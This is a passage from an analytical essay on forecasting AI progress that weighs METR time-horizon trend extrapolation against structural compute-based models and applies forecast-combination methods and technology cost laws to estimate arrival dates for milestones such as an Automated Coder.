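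She based this forecast mostly on a trend, with some judgement. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she forecast somewhat more because recent progress might have been faster. METR published its new set of tasks two weeks later. Extending the trends from Opus 4.5 to 31 December shows how much the forecast depended on choices that had little to do with her skill.

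| Models in the fit | Horizon at the end of 2026, old tasks | Horizon at the end of 2026, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 112 hours |

By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With ten months left, she found it hard to believe that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

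Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but teams routinely split a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. She doubted that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

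Cotra was right in March that her January forecast was too low, but she probably raised it too far. If the horizon was 40 hours when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November, and it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year. That is more than twice her January median but about half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had replaced its tasks again and does not measure every new model.

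In January she also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten concrete tasks by the end of the year. She gave it about an 80% chance on each of the five easier tasks and 20% on each of the five harder ones, so she expected about five successes. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed these forecasts on 13 August, with help from AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also found mathematical results good enough for a top journal, although it was less clear that it could write the paper. Nobody had found an AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests.

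That is about four successes with more than four months left, which fits Cotra's impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She relied on judgement rather than extrapolation for these forecasts, because most of the tasks had no earlier scores to extend. They probably make AI look more capable than it is, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and AI does better on those.

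### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared different groups' forecasts of AI progress over about 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Many of the forecasts came from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The table includes some of his own forecasts, which were generally higher than the panel's.

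| Question, for the end of 2026 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April |

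Todd's FrontierMath forecast is especially odd compared with the 2025 survey, whose respondents predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd predicted a lower score, even though he was forecasting months later and for a date a year further away. He missed by a very large margin despite having better information and a good general understanding of AI.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the old one, and he often forecast something in between. He also measured gains in benchmark scores in percentage points, which treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%. On the scale where ability grows steadily, it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes were in how he weighted and drew the trends, and his forecasts improved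 after he corrected them at the end of 2025.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new results. Forecasters had no trend to start from, because AI had never solved a problem of that kind.

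Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only by a little. His rule of thumb was that whatever they predicted for the next six months happened within six to 18 months. "A little" is generous, because an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. Company leaders also see unreleased models and have some control over when their products are released. A good record could reflect this inside knowledge, which outsiders can't gain by adopting the leaders' way of thinking.

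None of these scores separate the effect of a forecaster's method from the effects of their starting value, choice of data and general attitude to AI. The questions were also not independent. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose when AI progress sped up, much as all the states in an election share one national swing. Anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have done well on most questions, whatever their method. If progress had slowed after 2024, the same people would probably have ranked near the bottom, and superforecasters who assumed a return to the older trend would have scored well.

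### Sixty-two other technologies

AI offers only one, recent history, so technologies with longer records are useful too. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws on cost and production data they had collected for 62 technologies. They repeatedly fitted each law to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with later costs.

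Two of the laws correspond closely to the two ways of forecasting AI. A generalised version of Moore's law is a trend in time, under which the cost $c$ falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience, measured by the total number of units ever made, $x$:

$$c = c_0 e^{-mt} \quad \text{(Moore)}, \qquad c = B x^{-w} \quad \text{(Wright)}.$$

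Wright's law is a simple structural model, because the forecaster must project production and then calculate the cost from it. It gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close behind. Nagy and colleagues found a reason for the near-tie. Production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, and if $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, Wright's law becomes

$$c \propto e^{-wgt}.$$

This is Moore's law with $m = wg$. While production keeps growing at the same rate, the two laws give the same forecast, so even a perfect record for one is no evidence against the other.

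To separate the effect of accumulated experience from that of a trend over time, researchers need a case in which production changes pace for reasons unrelated to cost. Otherwise, falling prices might also be raising production by leading people to buy more. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used military production in the Second World War. The government ordered according to the needs of the war rather than falling prices, and production no longer rose smoothly with time. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend that continued regardless of production.

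Suppose a product becomes 20% cheaper each time total production doubles, and total production has been growing 30% a year. Its cost then falls 8.1% a year. If growth in total production drops to 10%, the two laws give different forecasts.

| Explanation of the past fall in cost | Annual fall after production slows |
|---|---|
| Time alone (Moore) | 8.1% |
| Half time, half experience | 5.6% |
| Experience alone (Wright) | 3.0% |

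AI's record from 2019 to 2025 resembles those of the 62 technologies more than those of the wartime factories, so it cannot show whether structural models or trends forecast better. If compute accounted for half of AI progress, matching the split in wartime production, halving the growth rate of compute would cut growth in the time horizon by a quarter. The time horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from 6.8 months to about nine. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would fall by half, which would lengthen the doubling time to 13.6 months.

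The wartime split is a reason to doubt both extremes, but applying it directly to AI would be a mistake. The study measured the cost of making military equipment, whereas the time horizon measures what a new product can do. Some wartime progress continued regardless of production, and that part may have no close equivalent in AI, where better algorithms depend on researchers and experiments that the same investors pay for.

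## Deciding how much weight each forecast gets

There is so little evidence about which method is more accurate that a forecaster whose structural forecast is 2032 and whose trend forecast is 2028 has to weight them partly by judgement. Election forecasters face a milder version of this problem. AI forecasters can borrow election forecasters' reasoning, but not their weights or their methods for estimating those weights.

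### Where the election comparison breaks down

An election has a fixed date, so a model like Linzer's can reduce the weight on fundamentals as the vote approaches. AI forecasters don't know the lead time, because they are trying to predict the date. If they apply the election rule, the weights favour whichever forecast they start from. Someone who starts from the trend's date of 2028 assumes a lead time of one or two years and gives most of the weight to the trend. Someone who starts from 2032 assumes a lead time of more than five years and gives more weight to the structural model.

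Election forecasters can also use past results to calculate how far fundamentals and early polls usually miss, and whether they tend to miss in the same direction. AI forecasters have no such results to use, because transformative AI has never arrived. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's structural model, thought that testing it on data from before 2026 was probably not feasible, because the main effect in the model is AI automating research, and AI had done very little of that before 2025. Forecasters can check predictions about benchmarks and revenue instead, but a method that predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be wrong about which score corresponds to transformative AI.

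Polls don't have this problem, because they ask about the outcome itself. A late poll and an election result are both shares of the vote. AI indicators come in hours, index points or dollars, and the forecaster has to decide what reading would count as arrival. In Linzer's model, a poll with sampling variance $v$ has a variance of $v + k\sigma^2$ as a forecast of opinion $k$ days later. An AI indicator needs another term,

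$$v + k\sigma^2 + c^2,$$

where $c$ is the typical error in converting the indicator into the milestone. The middle term shrinks as the event approaches, but $c$ does not. It may be large. By Naam's estimate, the time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, an even wider gap than for METR's chart. The trend's weight should therefore rise more slowly than the polls' weight does, and stop rising sooner.

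Gelman and King expected polls to drift towards the fundamentals forecast because voters learn more during the campaign. AI forecasters have no comparable reason to expect a capability trend to shift towards the date a structural model predicts. If the two disagree, the structural model may be wrong.

The two kinds of evidence also overlap more in AI forecasting than in election forecasting. Researchers need a benchmark even to calculate effective compute, whereas economic statistics and polls come from different sources. And more capable AI can speed up the research that produces its successors, while a lead in the polls does not improve the economy.

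Despite these differences, the weight on each source should depend on its expected error at the given lead time, with an allowance for errors the sources share. AI forecasters have to judge the size of those errors, so they should try several values and see how much the predicted date changes.

### A weighted average of two dates

Let $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviations of the errors in the structural and trend forecasts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between those errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the structural forecast gets a weight of $w$ and the trend gets the rest, the variance of the combined date is

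$$w^2\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_t^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_s\sigma_t.$$

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_t^2 - \rho\sigma_s\sigma_t}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2\rho\sigma_s\sigma_t}.$$

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. When the forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, it is the same as the inverse-variance rule from the election example.

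Suppose the structural forecast is 2032.5 (mid-2032), give or take three years, and the trend forecast is the start of 2028, give or take two. These errors are hypothetical, but their size is realistic. In the simplified run of Kwa's model, changing one uncertain parameter moved the wait from 2.9 years to 8.2. For the trend, the uncertainty in METR's data came to about six months. Requiring a working year rather than a working month added 15 months, and Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work added 22. If these were independent standard deviations, the total would be

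$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.25^2 + 1.83^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}.$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the structural forecast gets a weight of 4/13, or 0.31, and the combined date is 2028 + 0.31 × 4.5, or about May 2029. With a correlation of 0.3, the weight falls to 2.2/9.4, or 0.23, and the combined date is January 2029.

| Correlation of errors | Structural weight | Combined date | Standard deviation |
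|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2029.4 | 1.7 years |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 2029.1 | 1.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 2028.3 | 2.0 years |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 2026.9 | 2.0 years |

The assumptions explain why the combined date in the last row is earlier than either forecast. If the two methods usually miss in the same direction and the structural model misses by more, a late structural date suggests that both dates are too late. The structural model's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds two thirds. Vasnev and Wang found that negative weights appear when highly correlated forecasts with similar variances are combined. Estimates of the weights are then very unstable, and replacing negative weights with zero makes them more stable. Vasnev and Wang don't recommend always making this replacement, but it makes sense for an AI forecaster who has guessed the correlation.

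Evidence from other technologies suggests that the correlation could be quite high. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts based on accumulated production with cost forecasts based only on time. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. METR's AI model probably also shares some errors with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because Kwa based it on that group's model and took some parameter values from other timelines models. But structural and trend forecasts of AI differ more in their data than the two cost forecasts did. A correlation between 0.3 and 0.6 seems reasonable, which would give the structural model 7% to 23% of the weight.

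The formula also assumes that neither forecast is biased. Most AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were too low, so one might move both dates earlier before combining them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes a correction for errors that persist from one period to the next. Combinations with supposedly optimal weights had performed poorly on new data, and the correction made them competitive. Economists can estimate such a correction from a long series of errors, but AI forecasters have essentially one episode of unexpectedly fast progress, which justifies a small correction at most.

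### The case for equal weights

A forecaster could instead ignore the formula and average the two dates, which gives early 2030. Plain averages have matched or beaten carefully calculated weights so often that researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, found that simple combinations often do better than methods that try to estimate the best weights from past errors. Wang and colleagues give a more recent example from the M4 forecasting competition, where a plain average came third on yearly data.

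The usual explanation is that forecasters cannot estimate the best weights accurately. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that an estimated weight is often further from the best weight than an equal weight is. Estimated weights may also stop being suitable when the process being forecast changes.

The AI example shows how much a wrong estimate could worsen the forecast. If the trend's error really is two years and the errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 1.66 years with the calculated weights and 1.80 with equal weights, a difference of less than two months. If the trend's true error is four years, the standard deviation is 2.9 years with the calculated weights and 2.5 with equal weights, a difference of five months in favour of equal weights.

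The exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If $w^*$ is the best weight, using $w$ instead adds

$$(w - w^*)^2\,(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2\rho\sigma_s\sigma_t)$$

to the variance. In the uncorrelated example, a weight that is wrong by 0.1 raises the standard deviation by only about two weeks. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly finds that uncertainty in the forecasts themselves can easily swamp the effect of different weights. Moving from the calculated weights to equal ones changes the AI date by about ten months, while METR's different fitting periods alone moved the trend date by a year. Improving the two forecasts is therefore usually a better use of time than refining their weights.

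There are good objections to equal weights, however. Most of the studies combine forecasts of things like economic growth, which have many forecasts and regular results. An average of only two forecasts can be worse than the better one. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, equal weights give a standard deviation of 2.04 years, slightly worse than the trend's two years alone.

A forecaster who averages three trend forecasts with one structural forecast gives trends 75% of the weight, perhaps without meaning to. The PollyVote avoids this by averaging within each kind of forecast first. Wang and colleagues write that combining forecasts is unlikely to help much if they all use nearly the same information.

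Equal weights are a sensible starting point when neither method clearly has the smaller error. A forecaster should have a specific reason to change them, such as a very short lead time or a test that has stopped working.

### How a trend's error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and polystyrene, to calculate how quickly trend forecasts become less reliable. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average of $\mu$ each year, plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks accumulate, so if a technology's cost falls unusually far in one year, later changes start from that lower cost.

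To forecast the cost $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and extend the average change over the previous $m$ years. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

$$K^2 \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term inside the brackets represents unpredictable future shocks. The $\tau^2/m$ term represents error in the estimated slope, which grows faster with lead time than the shock term does and shrinks with more years of data. The fraction in front corrects for estimating $K$ from a short record.

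They tested the formula by making thousands of forecasts from past data, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with lead time at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implied, probably because shocks persist, so a good year tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well.

Applying this to AI requires turning an error in the indicator into an error in the date. Dividing by the annual rate of progress does this approximately. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic, with $K$ equal to about 0.76 times the rate of progress plus a small constant. Leaving out the constant, a typical yearly shock is worth about nine months of progress. With six years of annual data, as for METR's time horizon from 2019 to 2025, and squared errors doubled for persistence, the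 error in the date is about

$$\sigma_t \approx 0.76\sqrt{2 \times \frac{5}{3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{6}\right)} \text{ years}.$$

At a lead time of 18 months this gives 1.9 years, close to the two years in the earlier example. The table shows how the trend's weight changes with lead time if the errors are uncorrelated. In one column the structural error stays at three years, and in the other it grows steadily from three years at a lead time of one year to six at a lead time of ten.

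| Lead time | Trend error | Trend weight, constant structural error | Trend weight, growing structural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 80% | 80% |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 64% | 68% |
| 5 years | 4.2 years | 34% | 52% |
| 10 years | 7.2 years | 15% | 41% |

Assuming a constant structural error suits elections, where the fundamentals are mostly known months ahead and the error of a forecast based on them barely changes with lead time. The last column is more realistic for AI, because structural forecasters also have to project compute and labour by extending trends. In that column, the trend still gets about half the weight at five years. If structural errors grew exactly as fast as trend errors, the weights would not change with lead time.

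These percentages are rough. METR's time horizon has improved faster than any of the 53 technologies, so applying their relationship between progress and volatility to it is an extrapolation. The calculation also leaves out the error in converting time horizon into a milestone.

### The case for trusting straight lines

Farmer and Lafond's results are also the best general argument for trend extrapolation. Every technology in their data had its own history of inventions, shortages and changes in demand, and some had clear breaks in their trends. The method worked without any information about why costs were falling, and the breaks were not large or common enough to make its forecasts useless.

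Adding a cause to a forecast often improves it very little. Wright's law and Moore's law, for example, performed almost equally well. Detailed knowledge does not guarantee accuracy either. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

For AI, this suggests that forecasters should keep extending a trend unless they have a specific reason to expect a change, not just a general feeling that the pace cannot last. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they had plausible arguments for departing from the trend.

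However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of such a record would not have known which to drop, so the remaining trends look somewhat more reliable than they would have at the time. Progress at the longest lead times was also slightly slower than the trends predicted.

A forecaster who trusts straight lines still has to choose which line to use. In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasts improved when they were fitted to longer periods, up to 16 years, the longest tested. That favours METR's trend since 2019 over its trend since 2024. But the shorter trend did better in the backtest from March 2025, though that is a single case covering less than a year. If the faster pace since 2024 has a known cause that is likely to continue, the recent trend is the better choice. Otherwise, a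 forecaster could reasonably give some weight to both.

The starting point also needs care. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value because real gains in technology are usually permanent. But measurement errors are temporary, so starting from one very uncertain reading, such as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, could carry a large error into every later date. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise the measured horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to bring a milestone forward by about seven to ten weeks at the post-2023 rate. Starting from a fitted line or several recent models reduces the effect of noise in any single reading, but it doesn't reduce an error common to all of them.

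### Averaging dates or mixing distributions

Averaging the two dates in the original example gives May 2029, with a standard deviation of 1.7 years if the errors are uncorrelated. This is smaller than either forecast's standard deviation, as it should be if both are noisy estimates of the same quantity and their errors partly cancel.

A forecaster can instead mix the two probability distributions. With the same weights, the mixture assigns a 31% chance that the structural model's distribution is the right one and a 69% chance that the trend's is. The average date stays the same, but the variance becomes

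$$w\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\sigma_t^2 + w(1-w)d^2,$$

where $d$ is the gap between the dates. With $d = 4.5$, the standard deviation is 3.1 years. The chance that the milestone arrives after the start of 2034 is under 1% if the forecaster averages the dates and about 10% in the mixture.

For AI, mixing the forecasts is usually better than averaging their dates. The gap between 2028 and 2032 comes mainly from unresolved questions, such as how fast greater capability leads to automation, rather than from random errors that cancel. The answer is close to 2032 if the structural model is right about that, and close to 2028 if the trend is right. Averaging the dates would give a confident forecast of 2029, which neither the model nor the trend supports.

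*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) also gives a reason to use equal weights in a mixture. If the forecasts are likely to perform equally well on average, the best weights under many common scoring rules are those that maximise the expected disagreement within the mixture. With two forecasts, this disagreement is proportional to $w(1-w)$, which is highest when each gets half the weight. The paper presents equal performance as a plausible default when forecasters are very uncertain about the weights.

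Mixing also avoids the problem of the unknown lead time. The forecaster can ask whether the milestone will have arrived by the start of 2029, 2032 or 2037, rather than when it will arrive. Each question has a fixed lead time, so the forecaster can use different weights for each.

The calculation has to exclude dates that have already passed. A bell curve centred on the start of 2028 with a standard deviation of two years puts about 30% of its probability before December 2026, but the milestone had not arrived by then. The following table removes the probability before that date from both forecasts and scales up the rest. The weights come from the column where the structural error grows.

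| Milestone reached by the start of | Trend forecast | Structural forecast | Weight on trend | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 56% | 9% | 68% | 41% |
| 2032 | 97% | 42% | 52% | 70% |
| 2037 | 100% | 93% | 41% | 96% |

The weights were derived for dates, so applying them to probabilities is a rule of thumb, and the forecaster should check that the combined probability never falls from one year to the next. The 96% is also too high, because both bell curves give too little probability to progress stalling. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues used much longer tails. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

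### Three indicators that agree

The AI Futures Project used a mixture of this kind for its August forecasts. Each forecaster set weights for versions of the model based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, and the group combined the results. Uplift got the most weight. The AI Futures Project says this is because uplift has a clearer link to the Automated Coder and grows more regularly with effective compute than time horizon does. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, while revenue is the least direct sign of coding ability.

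These are good reasons for choosing weights when there is no track record. They concern both $c$, the error in converting an indicator into a milestone, and the quality of the readings. But one could argue for giving time horizon more weight, because the uplift figures rely heavily on employees' impressions.

The three versions gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently". They were independent in that he had guessed the parameters without calculating the resulting dates in advance, but they were not statistically independent, because all three share one model of effective compute and automation. The versions differ in what sets the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives, which is either time horizon, revenue, or the current growth of uplift.

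The same forecasters also chose the parameters for every version. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If three forecasts each have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a standard deviation of

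$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}.$$

Suppose each of the three versions is typically wrong by two years. Averaging them reduces the error to 1.15 years if their errors are independent, but only to 1.86 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, the three dates would usually lie within a year or so of one another even when all were wrong by several years, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right.

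The forecasts differed much more between forecasters than between Kokotajlo's three versions. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three used the same model and indicators, so the gap of more than two years came from their parameter guesses, weights and final adjustments. Halstead also thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

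Kokotajlo also checked the result against the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. This check uses a wider range of predictions, but they include uplift and revenue, and his group wrote the scenario.

METR's November report on Anthropic was a harsher test, because it implied a speed-up that all three August forecasts had treated as very unlikely. According to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the group soon brought that date forward. This shows that agreement between the indicators had not protected the forecasts from an error in their shared model. The August dates for the Automated Coder may still be right, since nobody can score them yet.

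The agreement still has some value. If the revenue version had pointed to 2040, the forecasters would have learned that at least one set of assumptions was wrong. To learn more, they would need indicators that other people had collected from other companies, and a separately built structural model. The group's November forecasts only partly met these requirements. They included several new extrapolations, but much of the evidence came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company's own chart of automated tasks, and reports of how much AI speeds up users' work.

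### Which method should lead

The weights in the worked examples are meant for cases where both methods are working normally. The table lists situations in which a forecaster should use different weights.

| Situation | Method that should lead | Reason | Sign that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone is probably less than two years away | Trend | Errors in the slope have little time to accumulate | Several new models in a row fall far from the line |
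| The test is saturated | Structural model | New readings no longer show how capable the best models are | A harder test on which those models score in the middle of the range |
| Growth in compute or labour has changed | Structural model | The fitted line assumes the old growth rate | The indicator keeps its old slope for a year or more after the change |
| AI cannot yet do the task | Structural model, with a wide range | Scores near zero do not contain a usable slope | Several models score clearly above zero |
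| AI is speeding up AI research | Structural model with feedback | Greater capability raises the rate of progress | Capability rises but the speed-up does not, or extra compute accounts for it |

After a test saturates, the forecaster can still use the last reliable reading as a starting point and project forward from it with the structural model. METR's new tasks may restore some of the trend's weight.

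A change in the inputs may take time to affect the indicator, since models released this year reflect earlier research and computing power, so the table allows a year before reversing the choice. If compute growth slows after 2028 and Whitfill and colleagues are right about its effects, a forecaster who waits for the indicator to slow will keep predicting dates that are too early. If the indicator is still on its old trend a year or more later, something else, such as AI labour, has probably made up for the slower growth in compute.

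When AI cannot do a task at all, Erdil's objection to extrapolation applies, but a structural forecast can be almost as uninformative. Forecasters should give its date a wide range and reduce its weight quickly once real scores appear. If scores rise as suddenly as they did on ARC-AGI-3, forecasters may have only a few to use in adjusting that weight.

The hardest case is feedback from AI research, because it can occur when the lead time is short, and the table gives more weight to the trend at short lead times. A trend fitted to recent data already includes some of the feedback, which may be enough for forecasts of the next few months. For later dates, the forecaster needs a model of how much faster progress becomes as AI improves.

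Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. This distinction is useful for weighting because a measured speed-up in research can bring the date of an Automated Coder forward almost directly, while the date of transformative AI also depends on later steps that METR did not assess.

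A forecaster could also change the weights too much because of one report. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. If compute for experiments explains much of the faster pace, as Tadepalli argues, the situation in late 2026 partly reflects a change in how fast inputs are growing, and the forecaster should project how long that compute can keep growing.

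In either case, a structural model should start from the speed-up METR measured. A forecaster could run it once with most of the speed-up attributed to AI labour and once with most of it attributed to compute, then combine both results with the trend. For an Automated Coder expected in 2027 or 2028, the trend should still get at least half the weight. For transformative AI in the 2030s, the structural forecasts should usually get more, because the trend in coding is weak evidence about the physical and judgement tasks that AI cannot yet do.
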